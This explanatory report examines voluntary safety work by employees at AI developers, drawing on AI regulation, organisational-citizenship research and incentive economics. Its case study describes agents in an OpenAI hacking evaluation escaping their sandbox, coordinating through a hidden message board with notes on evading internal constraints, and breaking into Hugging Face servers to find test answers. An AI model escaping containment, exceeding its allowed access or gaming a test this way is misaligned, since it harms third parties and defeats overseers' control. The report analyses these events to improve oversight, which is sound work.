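# Voluntary safety work by employees at AI developers: what drives it and what weakens it

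## The rules AI developers work under and what they leave to staff

Voluntary safety work is work an employee does to reduce harm from AI systems when no law, binding company policy or assigned duty requires it. Examples include an engineer running a test that nobody asked for and a researcher raising a concern about a training run with someone who has the power to stop it. How much this work matters depends on what the formal rules already require. At the companies that build the most capable AI systems, those rules are new and change often, and the companies write many of them themselves.

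An AI developer, or "lab", is a company that trains advanced general-purpose models. These are programs that learn from very large amounts of text, images and code and can then write, answer questions or operate other software. The best-known developers include OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta, xAI (Grok) and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba. Models increasingly run as agents, carrying out long tasks with software tools and little supervision.

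Employees at AI developers do roughly four kinds of job. Researchers design models, train them and measure what they can do. Engineers build and run the computing systems used for training and testing, and some of them protect those systems from intruders. Product staff turn models into products that customers will pay for. Dedicated safety teams test for dangerous abilities, build monitoring, and work on alignment, the problem of getting a model to pursue the goals its makers intended. Only the safety teams work on safety full time, but the other groups make many of the decisions that safety depends on, and they are often the people watching when a model does something odd.

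### Law, company frameworks and assigned duties

Employees at AI developers work under three layers of formal rules, and the outermost is law. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of the largest general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives a developer 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows only 72 hours. Illinois has its own measure, SB 315. Apart from provisions that protect staff who speak up, these laws place their duties on the company, so they affect an individual engineer's work only once the company has turned them into a policy or a task.

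Company safety frameworks form the middle layer. OpenAI has its Preparedness Framework, Anthropic its Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework. Each lists capabilities that could do great harm, such as autonomous hacking, and ties safeguards to them. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of senior safety staff must assess what a new model can do and whether the safeguards are adequate, and then make a recommendation to the company's leadership. Companies also have narrower policies that bind staff just as firmly. Since August 2026, OpenAI has required automated monitoring of models' written reasoning whenever a model at or above a set level of capability is in training or being tested with tools, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

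Some company policies restrain staff. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in 2026 for breaking what it called "clear policies for handling sensitive information", according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. The three dispute this and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Whoever is right, a confidentiality policy like this is a formal rule with harsher consequences for an individual than anything in the AI Act.

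The innermost layer of rules consists of the duties assigned to a particular person by a manager or a job description. OpenAI has published an unusually exact one. When its monitoring system pages staff about the most severe kind of alert, they must pause the activity in question unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

A developer can only lobby over the law, but it can rewrite the other two layers, its own safety policy and the duties it assigns to staff. SB 53 makes changing the policy somewhat harder, because a large developer must follow its published framework and, within 30 days of a material change, publish the new version with a justification. The law does not stop a developer from weakening the text, and Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development from its own policy in February 2026. Assigned duties change even faster. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată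 ani la rând de propriii angajați* relays a Reuters report in which one source said that about a quarter of the engineers responsible for OpenAI's production systems switched to security work in August. The switch was good for safety, but a manager could reverse it just as quickly.

### The Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit software flaws. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards so that the results would show the models' full ability. The models, running as agents, were supposed to stay in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without free access to the internet, but they got out. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for much of the field, largely to find answers to the test. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded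 four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

People at OpenAI had seen parts of the problem well before that. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August gives the most detailed account. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board where agents left notes for one another. The team also saw internet access that the test's rules forbade. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a hacking evaluation and found that agents were using an internal server both as a message board and as a way into the wider network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

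The server failed late on 4 July. The next day another alert brought in incident responders, who found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of it. They took the server offline, revoked credentials and closed the known routes. The leaders responsible for detection and response did not yet know that the message board existed or understand why it mattered. Hacking evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July agents had internet access again and had started a new message board.

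Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. OpenAI's security tool flagged unusual activity on 19 July, and responders began stopping the evaluation. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among the files OpenAI's agents had collected. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

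The gap between 27 June and 5 July is the most instructive part of this case. Responders already knew of the message board in June, and a separate team had seen the same kind of activity a month earlier, but the people making decisions in July did not have this information. OpenAI's summary does not make clear whether the May team reported what it saw, or to whom. The remedy would be quite different if the team stayed silent than if it reported the activity and got no answer. OpenAI's own judgement of the delay is also inconsistent. It writes in the technical report that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the blog post of the same day it uses "should" instead of "could".

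Most of what the public knows about the staff's part in the incident comes from OpenAI itself. The independent inquiry, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), examined the agents. It was written by two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a contractor for Redwood Research. In a Reuters report that The Standard published as *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, sources described earlier oddities, including notes with instructions for getting around OpenAI's internal constraints. They also credited staff with spotting clues in internal logs over the weekend of 18–19 July. OpenAI said that the reporting contained "several inaccuracies" but did not name them.

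California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" in the weeks before the attack. It also says OpenAI claimed to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, which is hard to reconcile with the order of events in the technical report. No court has tested the allegations. OpenAI replied, in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that the suit singles it out over a problem every major lab has identified. That reply has some merit, since Anthropic and Meta both disclosed in the weeks after the attack that their models had hacked real systems during testing, as Axios noted.

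### Why the rules ran out

Nobody had written a rule for agents in separate test runs that leave each other notes and pool what they find. Security teams have procedures for outside intruders, and researchers have long known that models cheat on tests. This behaviour has elements of both, and OpenAI concedes that it does not always fit the established categories of safety or security incident. The company began drafting escalation triggers for unauthorised coordination between agents, and settling which teams must respond and who may stop a run, only after the break-in. An employee who had pressed the issue in May would have had no such rules to cite.

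The law was no better prepared. The AI Act exempts research and testing on a model before it reaches the market, and *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) pointed out that Europe's rules may not cover the model OpenAI blames, a research prototype the company never meant to release. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can also count, but only outside a test built to provoke such deception and only if the episode shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A large break-in with no physical harm arguably meets neither definition. California's suit relies on public nuisance and unfair competition, general laws much older than any AI statute.

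OpenAI already had software that reads a model's reasoning for signs of misconduct, but had not applied it to the evaluations involved in the incident. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably too favorable, because OpenAI had since improved its monitoring with the incident in mind. This particular gap mostly called for a better rule, and OpenAI has now closed it with a binding requirement. Voluntary effort still matters because somebody has to notice that a safeguard covers the products and not the tests, and before the requirement existed, that was not clearly anyone's job.

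Better rules would still leave other gaps, because it is much easier to require an action than to require that it be done well. The on-call staff in June seem to have done what their role required: they received an alert, investigated it and correctly identified the source. But they misjudged what the finding meant. A rule can set a 30-minute deadline and require a written reason for letting a run continue, but it cannot easily require the responder to be curious about why agents in separate tests were talking to each other, or to call a colleague in alignment research who might know. A supervisor or regulator reading the record afterwards would have trouble telling a careful "no need to stop" from a lazy one.

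Staff can also notice faults that others are not in a position to see. The team that noticed the message board in May was watching an agent at work, which neither an inspector nor a board committee would have been doing. The Reuters report in Mediafax describes researchers who frequently modified internal testing tools without a rigorous security check of each change. If that is accurate, the person who makes such a change may for some time be the only one who knows that it has created a vulnerability. According to the same report, five people said that concerns about security weaknesses, such as overly broad access to internal documents, had reached OpenAI's executives and board. OpenAI responds that separate, restricted systems protect its most sensitive projects. Executives can write a rule against a fault only after someone close to it has told them about it, and staff often do so voluntarily.

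The 30-minute rule was already public when, on 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run escaped its sandbox and reached an outside chatbot, according to the complaint described in International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. OpenAI's systems allegedly detected this within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. The alert may not have ranked among the most severe, or it may have and the responders were slow. The allegation is unproven and does not settle which. Either way, the outcome during those two hours depended on whether anyone who saw the alert chose to treat it as urgent.

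## What counts as voluntary safety work

An employee who treats a doubtful alert as urgent may be doing what her role requires, or more than anyone could ask of her. An outsider often cannot tell which, and her colleagues might disagree. Organisational psychologists have tried since the early 1980s to distinguish required from voluntary work in ordinary workplaces. Their definitions are a good place to start, though none quite fits an AI developer.

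### Definitions from other workplaces

The most influential definition comes from Dennis Organ, a management scholar who helped coin the term organisational citizenship behaviour (OCB). Podsakoff, Whiting and colleagues quote his 1988 version in *Individual- and Organizational-Level Consequences of Organizational Citizenship Behaviors* (2009). Under this definition, the behaviour is discretionary, meaning an employee could skip it without breaking any term of the job. It is also "not directly or explicitly recognized by the formal reward system". Finally, it helps the organisation to function "in the aggregate", meaning that many favours to colleagues together make a difference, even if a single one does not.

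The evidence contradicts the claim that OCB goes unrewarded. Podsakoff and colleagues pooled 168 samples covering 51,235 people and found that employees who did more OCB got better performance ratings and fared better when managers allocated rewards. The correlation between OCB and ratings (0 means no relation, 1 a perfect one) was 0.62 when the same person judged both, probably in part because bosses rate people they like higher on everything. It was lower but still meaningful, at 0.32, when different people judged them.

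In 1997 Organ dropped the requirement that OCB be outside the job description and unrewarded. He redefined it as performance that supports the "social and psychological environment" in which people do their main tasks. That makes it almost the same as contextual performance, which the psychologists Borman and Motowidlo had introduced in 1993. Contextual performance covers useful conduct outside the technical core of a job, such as volunteering for additional tasks, helping colleagues, following procedures and defending the organisation's objectives, even if a job description asks for it or a bonus rewards it. This breadth suits a manager deciding whom to promote, but it is less useful here, because an engineer could score highly by obeying the confidentiality policy and defending the launch schedule while doing nothing about the risks of the model.

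Two related terms leave more room for conflict. Prosocial organisational behaviour covers acts meant to improve the welfare of a person, a group or the organisation, and the organisation need not gain from them. Extra-role behaviour, a term from Van Dyne, Cummings and McLean Parks (1995), means trying to benefit the organisation by going beyond what the employer expects. It includes whistleblowing and principled dissent, in which employees protest against something they consider unjust, and both of these create problems for management. Extra-role behaviour is therefore closer than OCB to what a worried AI researcher might do, though the term still applies only if she is trying to help her employer.

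In research on industrial accidents, *Perceptions of Safety at Work* (Griffin and Neal, 2000) separates safety compliance from safety participation, a framework that two studies supported. *Safety Climate and Safety Behaviour* (Neal and Griffin, 2002) defines compliance as the core activities that keep a workplace safe, such as following standard procedures and wearing protective equipment. Participation includes helping coworkers with safety issues, joining voluntary safety activities and attending safety meetings. It does little directly for the employee's own safety but helps build an environment that supports safety. In Neal and Griffin's model, both kinds of behaviour depend on an employee's knowledge, skill and motivation, and safety climate affects them by changing these. The supporting studies relied on employees' reports of their own behaviour.

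Participation is not always voluntary, because a company can make safety meetings compulsory. The reference to personal safety also does not apply at an AI developer, where safety procedures mostly protect other people.

Safety citizenship is the closest of the borrowed terms. *Safety citizenship behavior (SCB) in the workplace* describes it as discretionary, prosocial activity that is essential to managing risk in safety-critical industries. Examples include suggesting changes to safety practices, reporting people who violate safety rules and helping others with safety issues. These examples go back to Hofmann, Morgeson and Gerras (2003), who found that a good relationship with a supervisor led employees to see more of these acts as part of their role, but only where the safety climate was positive. Employees who saw more of the acts as part of their role also did more of them.

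The proposed explanation is that employees feel indebted to a good supervisor and respond by doing more of whatever their group values. If this carries over to AI developers, having a popular manager is not enough to produce voluntary safety work. An engineer who feels indebted to her manager will do extra testing if her team values testing, but she will probably just ship faster if it values shipping.

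### Who benefits

A more serious problem with applying Organ's definition here is that OCB must help the organisation function, whereas much voluntary safety work protects people who have never dealt with the company. If an OpenAI employee had stopped the hacking evaluation in June, Hugging Face would have benefited most, and the immediate effect on OpenAI would have been a delayed test.

Even ordinary citizenship behaviour does not reliably increase profits. Podsakoff and colleagues found that work units with more of it were more productive and efficient, but its correlation with profitability was only 0.15. That estimate came from five samples totalling 143 units, and the lower bound of its confidence interval was zero. They also cite a study of 116 insurance agencies in which helping by sales agents reduced sales. Safety work at an AI developer has a weaker commercial case than most helping,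 because so much of the benefit goes to people outside the firm.

One component of Organ's concept, sportsmanship, conflicts with voluntary safety work. It means tolerating less-than-ideal circumstances without complaining or exaggerating problems. An engineer who saw agents leaving notes for each other in May and decided not to make a fuss would have shown sportsmanship. Later researchers added voice, the raising of concerns and suggestions, to the list of citizenship behaviours. Speaking up and keeping quiet can therefore both raise a person's total score, so it is impossible to tell from a high total which of the two she did.

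Safety work counts as citizenship under Organ's definition when it prevents harms that come back to the company, because an AI developer that avoids such a disaster functions better than one that causes it. California's lawsuit against OpenAI is expensive, for example, and anyone who had prevented the break-in would have saved the company that expense. The argument is weaker for harms that nobody traces to their source, that arrive years later, or that many developers cause together. In those cases an employee can serve the public in ways that hurt her employer, and Organ's definition excludes such work because it is built around the organisation's interests.

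### Three questions

Asking three questions sorts the cases better than applying any one of these definitions. Did a formal rule require this person to do this at the time? Did the employer reward it? Whom did it protect?

Safety work is voluntary if no rule required the person to do it. The same test can be an assigned duty for someone on the safety team and voluntary for someone who builds chat features. Acts that a rule forbids also count as voluntary. Including them is uncomfortable but hard to avoid, because some of the most consequential safety decisions are decisions to disobey someone.

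Safety work can be voluntary even if it is rewarded. Otherwise, a surprise bonus in December could change whether something an engineer did in March was voluntary. It is still useful to ask about rewards, because work that everyone expects to lead to promotion is weak evidence of concern for safety and may stop when the promotions stop.

To count as safety work, an act must be intended to protect the public, not just the company's reputation, though many acts protect both. Because intent is what matters, an honest warning still counts if it turns out to be mistaken.

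### Hard cases

Suppose a safety researcher works weekends on a project her manager assigned. Her manager can require her to do the project but, unless her contract says otherwise, can't require her to work weekends. If she needs the extra time to meet the deadline, she is doing overtime on a required task, but if the project is already good enough and she goes back to check a result that bothers her, the check is voluntary. She may not know which of these she is doing.

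It is a much clearer case when an engineer writes an evaluation, a test of what a model can or tends to do, without being asked. No rule requires it, and any reward is uncertain and comes later. But a test of hacking ability can both warn a company about a dangerous model and give colleagues a target for making the next model better at hacking. The engineer's purpose makes it safety work, but the test may not reduce harm.

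In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team began directing a company-wide effort to strengthen defences, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 31 August 2026). Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers rotated out of model training, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

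The engineers were assigned this work, so it does not count as voluntary safety work, however useful it was. It also did not benefit only the public. Protecting a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) from theft protects the public from misuse, but it also protects Anthropic's most valuable property, and reliability work mainly serves customers. The security team's work may be closer to voluntary. Anthropic describes the team as acting "proactively" after judging that exposure was growing faster than the defences, though raising that kind of alarm is arguably a security team's job. The clearest case of voluntary work would be an engineer who met her exit criteria, returned to product work and kept fixing security flaws on the side.

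Some of the work done at a company hackathon, where staff set aside their normal work for a day or two to build something of their choice, counts as voluntary safety work. If a manager expects everyone to attend, attendance is close to an assigned duty, and prizes are a reward. But a participant who could build anything and chooses to build a tool for spotting deceptive models has still made a voluntary choice. Building a faster coding assistant is not safety work, even if the company calls the event a safety hackathon.

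Suppose an engineer delays a launch against instructions because she thinks a safeguard is broken. She is trying to protect users or the public, and she can expect a reprimand rather than a reward. Her delay is voluntary safety work unless the company's own safety framework requires the safeguard before launch. If it does, she is complying with a binding policy that her manager is breaking, and she can cite the written rule to defend herself. Counting the delay as voluntary safety work does not show that it was right, and a company would be hard to run safely if every engineer blocked launches on their own judgment.

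Signing a letter that the employer endorses is the weakest of the hard cases. Many Anthropic employees and some of its senior leaders signed the staff letter of July 2026, which called for greater coordination on the pace of AI development. The company has said it wants the industry to adopt a verifiable mechanism for this as soon as possible. No rule required anyone to sign, and the signatories hoped to protect the public, so signing counts as voluntary safety work. But it required little sacrifice, and some staff may have found it more awkward to decline because leaders had signed. Signing a letter that management opposed would be much better evidence of what the signatory cares about.

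### Why the boundary moves

The test assumes that employees know what the rules require, but they often disagree about this. Morrison (1994), in *Role Definitions and Organizational Citizenship Behavior*, surveyed 317 clerical workers and found that they differed in which behaviours they considered part of the job. These differences were related to their commitment and to the cues they took from people around them. They were also more likely to do something if they saw it as part of the job.

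Later researchers tried to separate two mechanisms. In *role enlargement*, employees with favourable attitudes come to define citizenship as part of their job and then do more of it. In *role discretion*, attitudes matter more for acts that employees regard as extra, because they feel free to skip them. *Justice, citizenship, and role definition effects* (2001) tested these ideas on two samples of supervisors paired with their subordinates and found that role definitions affected the link between attitudes and citizenship.

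Supervisors and the people they supervise disagree about which work is voluntary. In a comparison of 431 supervisor-subordinate pairs at one company in the United States, Australia, Japan and Hong Kong, supervisors defined their subordinates' jobs more broadly than the subordinates did. A research lead at an AI developer may think that reporting odd model behaviour is everyone's job, while the engineer who sees it considers reporting it a favour.

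The people who do the most voluntary safety work may therefore not think of it as voluntary. A committed engineer may say she never goes beyond her job for safety, because she considers all of it her job. Morrison's survey can't establish that seeing a task as part of the job leads people to do it, since people who already do something every week might start to see it that way. Either way, self-perception is a poor basis for a definition, so the test uses formal rules instead.

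Formal rules also change, because people come to expect voluntary extras. For example, an engineer writes an unrequested test before one launch, colleagues find it useful, and somebody asks her for it before the next. By the third launch, it is on a checklist with her name beside it. Companies can speed this up by telling all employees that they are responsible for safety. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* describes many of its goals as needing "large company-wide efforts" that cut across departments, and an employee who takes this seriously may feel obliged to help well before a manager assigns her a task.

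Safety work that was voluntary can become required when a developer changes its rules. Anthropic reports that automated monitors flagged defective training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false positives, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. An extra hour spent checking a doubtful flag may well have been voluntary under the looser criteria, but may simply be part of the job under the stricter ones.

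A fall in voluntary safety work can be good news if the company has made the extra tasks official duties and given people time for them. It can also mean that staff have stopped bothering. A rise can be bad news, because when a developer deletes a requirement from its safety policy, the work of employees who keep following it becomes voluntary.

### Five kinds of act and how to measure them

Voluntary safety work takes at least five forms. *Building* means making a test, tool or safeguard that nobody assigned. *Speaking up* means raising a concern or proposal with someone inside or outside the company who could act on it. *Organising* means getting colleagues to act together, for example through a joint letter. *Refusing* means declining or delaying work that seems dangerous. *Leaving* counts only when the purpose is to reduce harm, as when someone resigns in protest rather than for a better-paid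 job. One episode often involves several of these forms, since people who refuse usually say why, and people who resign have often complained for months first.

Researchers distinguish affiliative behaviour, which supports colleagues and maintains good relations, from challenging behaviour, which tries to change how things are done. Podsakoff and colleagues suggest that this distinction may matter more than whether an act is meant to help individuals or the organisation. Building a tool for a grateful safety team is mostly affiliative, but speaking up, organising and refusing usually are not. Findings about helpful coworkers are therefore weak evidence of whether employees will tell a vice-president to stop a training run.

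*Proactivity toward workplace safety improvement* uses the term "safety initiative" for proactive efforts to improve safety, and notes that little research has examined their causes or consequences. Most studies include these efforts in a broader measure of participation or citizenship. This gap is a problem for anyone interested in AI, because the paper predicts that initiative will matter most in changing environments where people cannot easily identify the risks in advance.

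A developer already holds records that could help to measure each kind of act, though every record has a blind spot.

| Kind of act | Record a developer could use | What the record would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Building | Code and test histories, compared with assigned tasks | Work that a manager later turned into an assignment |
| Speaking up | Incident reports, internal messages, complaints to regulators | Conversations, and concerns that people kept to themselves |
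| Organising | Signatures and joint requests to management | Private persuasion, and pressure to sign |
| Refusing | Requests to change project, launch approvals withheld | Quiet foot-dragging |
| Leaving | Departure dates, exit interviews, public statements | Motives that the person prefers not to give |

Other industries mostly rely on questionnaires. *Safety citizenship behavior (SCB) in the workplace* tested a questionnaire in four European countries and found that the answers fell into the same two groups, affiliative and change-oriented, in each. That consistency is encouraging for comparing developers in different countries. *Organizational support for the workforce and employee safety citizenship behaviors* used questionnaires in offshore oil and gas to examine whether employees respond with safety citizenship when their company looks after their health.

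An AI developer could not copy these scales unchanged. Older OCB questionnaires include the item "does not spend time in idle conversation". The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, reported that many groups discarded this item when researchers asked them to review the scales. The magazine remarked that it might describe good behaviour on a factory floor, "but not at Google". The groups then suggested 615 behaviours that they considered discretionary and valuable, which the researchers sorted into eight components, four of them new. At an AI developer, the old item might well measure the opposite of what it should, because idle conversation between teams is one way that news of the agents' message board could have reached the people who needed it in July.

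The result also depends on who answers, as the drop from 0.62 to 0.32 in Podsakoff and colleagues' data shows. Researchers studying hospital nurses had coworkers rate how well each nurse followed safety rules, and a developer could similarly have coworkers rate voluntary work. Coworkers see more than managers do, although they will miss a warning given in private.

The easiest numbers to find on voluntary safety work at AI developers are by-products of other reporting, and they tend to measure the wrong thing. In its August post, Anthropic gives the number of product engineers it reassigned, which measures assigned work, and says only that "many" employees signed the pacing letter. Even a full count of warnings would mean little without the number of people who saw something worth a warning. Ten reports in a month could come from the only ten engineers who noticed a fault, or from ten of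 the thousand who noticed it. A developer could measure the rate directly by planting a harmless anomaly in a test run, recording who looked at the logs, and counting how many of them told somebody. Many companies already do much the same with fake phishing emails. The exercise would measure only whether people speak up, and staff who discovered it might assume that the next real anomaly was a drill.

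## Pay, promotion and equity

A developer that found a way to count voluntary safety work would probably be tempted to pay for it. But staff already earn rewards for other work, and an engineer who spends an afternoon on a safety test nobody requested has less time for the work her manager will look at in her next review. The more her salary, promotion and shares depend on that work, the more she stands to lose by running the test.

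### The multitasking problem

Economists describe employment as a contract between a principal, who wants work done, and an agent, who does it. In most early models, the agent had a single task, so the main drawback of paying for results was that it exposed her to bad luck. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), the agent has several tasks, so pay also affects how she divides her attention among them. The multitasking problem is that rewarding the part of a job that is easy to measure draws effort away from the parts that are hard to measure.

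Holmstrom and Milgrom's leading example was a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. They mention a ninth-grade geography teacher in South Carolina who gave her students answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating. Piece rates, which pay a factory worker for each item, similarly lead workers to neglect the quality of the items or the condition of the machines if nobody checks.

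An employer can encourage a task either by rewarding it or by reducing the reward for whatever competes with it. If the employer can't measure the task, only the second approach will work. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that it can be best to pay a fixed wage, even when the competing task can be measured well. For example, homeowners hate building delays, yet their contracts seldom include a bonus for finishing on time. A contractor can finish sooner by taking less care, and care is much harder to measure than a completion date. In their model, even the smallest bonus for speed reduces the contractor's care to zero.

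That result depends on the assumption that people enjoy work up to a point. A contractor on a fixed fee does that amount of work anyway and doesn't mind how the owner divides it between tasks, so the owner can just ask for care. The assumption seems reasonable for AI researchers, many of whom would study models even on a flat salary.

Some evidence from other industries fits the theory. Electronics firms were more likely to employ their own sales staff instead of independent commissioned agents when managers found it hard to measure each person's sales. Fast-food franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales revenue after royalties, while managers of company-owned restaurants in the same chains typically had no explicit incentive pay. Neither pattern is a direct test of the theory, because franchisees differ from salaried managers in more than pay.

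Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend putting the measurable tasks in one job and the others in another. AI developers do something like this when they set up dedicated safety teams, whose members need not have launch targets. But some tasks can't be separated this way. The engineer watching a training run is best placed to notice something odd in it, even if another team is responsible for safety.

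### A worked illustration

The following example is invented and much simpler than Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. An engineer divides her effort between x, output that her employer measures, and s, safety work that it does not. She chooses the amounts that maximise

a·x + m·ln(s) − (x + s)²/2

Here a is the reward per unit of output, including its effect on her promotion prospects, and m is her personal motive for safety. The natural logarithm, ln, makes her first hour of safety work matter more to her than her tenth. The final term is the burden of effort, which grows faster the more she works.

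She does best when an extra unit of output and an extra unit of safety work each benefit her as much as the added effort burdens her. The benefit is a for output and m/s for safety work, and the burden is x + s for either. Setting these equal gives s = m/a and x = a − m/a.

Suppose m is 4. If a is also 4, she does 1 unit of safety work and 3 of output. If her employer raises a to 8, she does 0.5 units of safety work and 7.5 of output. She cares about safety as much as before and works twice as hard overall, but does half as much safety work. A manager who sees only her output would consider the new bonus a success. Her safety work would stay at 1 only if her personal motive, m, also doubled, perhaps because she came to identify more strongly with the people she protects.

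The formula holds only while she produces some output, which in this example requires a to be above 2. At 2 or below, she does 2 units of safety work and nothing else, so lowering a further has no effect. The logarithm also guarantees that she always does some safety work, which is an optimistic assumption. Finally, the example assumes that time spent on safety takes away from output. If an unrequested test also finds bugs that would have delayed the launch, raising a may lead her to do more testing.

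If the employer can measure safety work and pays b for each unit, her safety work becomes m/(a − b), again provided that she still produces some output. She does more safety work as the gap between the two rewards narrows.

| Reward for output (a) | Reward for safety (b) | Output (x) | Safety work (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 8 | 0 | 7.5 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| 8 | 7 | 4 | 4 |

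A reward of 4 for safety undoes the damage from doubling a. The employer has to be careful about going higher, because at a reward of 7.5 the engineer would stop producing output.

In practice, measures of safety work capture only part of it. A developer can count the tests an engineer adds but not how carefully she reads the results. Suppose the developer pays her per test, and her personal motive applies only to careful reading. She will choose whichever paid task earns more, and her careful reading will equal m, the strength of that motive, divided by the higher of the two rewards. If m is 4 and output earns 8, paying 10 for tests moves her from output to tests and reduces her careful reading from 0.5 to 0.4. Bonuses for hazard reports have the same weakness if they reward the number of reports.

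### Paying for safety

The illustration assumes that money does not affect m. Many psychologists and some economists doubt this because they think a payment or rule can reduce the effort people would have made unprompted, which is known as crowding out.

The most famous evidence comes from *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), which studied parents who were late to collect their children from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late pick-ups. Six centres, chosen at random, then began charging 10 shekels (about $2.70) for each child collected ten or more minutes late. After twelve weeks they dropped the fine without explanation, and the counting continued for another four weeks. The remaining four centres never charged a fine.

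| Late pick-ups per centre per week | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–16 | Weeks 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with a fine in weeks 5–16 | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without a fine | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

The popular explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, and the fine turned lateness into a service they could buy cheaply, since a babysitter cost 15 to 20 shekels an hour. Gneezy and Rustichini also offer a less familiar explanation. The contract gave a closing time but no penalty, so parents did not know what would happen if they came late too often, and might have feared that the centre would exclude their child. Parents could infer from the fine that 10 shekels was the worst they could expect. Lateness rose gradually over several weeks, as one would expect if parents were testing how much they could get away with.

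If payments remove guilt, any financial penalty for a safety lapse at an AI developer is dangerous. But if the fine mainly gave parents information, a developer can avoid the problem by making clear that serious or repeated lapses still have serious consequences.

A French town got the opposite result. Asnières-sur-Seine began fining late parents at its 32 children's centres in January 2013, and late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month to 96, according to Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d’une sanction*. They credit three features of the scheme: the town consulted parents first, it justified the fine by the trouble lateness caused staff rather than by the expense, and it raised the fine with the length of the delay and the parents' income, with exclusion as a last resort. The study compares one year with the next, so it can't show which feature caused the drop. But Gneezy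 and Rustichini's fine may have reassured parents that nothing worse would follow, and the threat of exclusion removes that reassurance. In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues put a version of the Haifa situation to people in an online survey, and fines reduced how often they expected to be late. This is weaker evidence than a count of late pick-ups, because people were predicting their own behaviour.

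Rewards can discourage voluntary work even if they don't change how much people care about the cause. Bénabou and Tirole (2006), in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, distinguish three reasons for doing a good deed: caring about the cause, wanting the reward, and wanting to look good to others or to oneself. An engineer who spends an unpaid weekend testing a model for deception shows her colleagues that she cares about safety. If the company pays a bonus for such tests, they may suspect that she did it for the money.

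Bénabou and Tirole put a number on this loss of credit. In the simplest case, where caring about the cause and caring about money are unrelated, the weight that observers give to a good deed as evidence of public spirit is

1 / (1 + y²·σ_y²/σ_a²)

where y is the reward, σ_a measures how much people differ in caring about the cause, and σ_y how much they differ in caring about money. If the two spreads are equal, the weight falls from 1 without a reward to 0.5 when y is 1 and 0.2 when y is 2. A reward reduces good deeds overall when people lose more in reputation than they gain in money. In the model, this tends to happen over a middle range, and a big enough reward still works.

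Bénabou and Tirole find support in an experiment by Mellström and Johannesson, who asked 238 people to join a blood-donor programme. Without payment, 52% of women and 28% of men agreed. An offer of about $7 reduced the women's rate to 30% and raised the men's slightly, to 37%. When people could pass the money to a cancer charity, the women's rate was 53%. Bénabou and Tirole suggest that appearing compassionate matters more to women. That may be true, but the three conditions and two sexes left only about 40 people in each group, which is a small sample to support that explanation.

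Studies of actual blood donation have mostly found that rewards work. Freakonomics' *Is Paying for Blood a Good Idea After All?* describes a review by Lacetera, Macis and Slonim of 19 kinds of incentive, from gift cards to a day off. All except a free cholesterol test increased donations. Macis points out that much of the early evidence for crowding out came from surveys and hypothetical choices. Payments for conservation also look fairly safe. *Payment for ecosystem services and crowding of conservation behavior* (Vorlaufer, Steimanis and Plassenberg, 2025) pooled experiments with 2,894 people who use natural resources such as land, and found that payments increased conservation and did not reduce it after they ended.

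*Incentive Contracts Crowd Out Voluntary Cooperation* (2024) found in eight laboratory experiments that incentive contracts can reduce voluntary cooperation even after the incentives have ended. Irsova's meta-analysis suggests that financial incentives may have little effect on performance, whether they help or harm it. After correcting for journals' tendency to publish striking results, it found that the average effect was zero or tiny in field experiments and weak in laboratory experiments.

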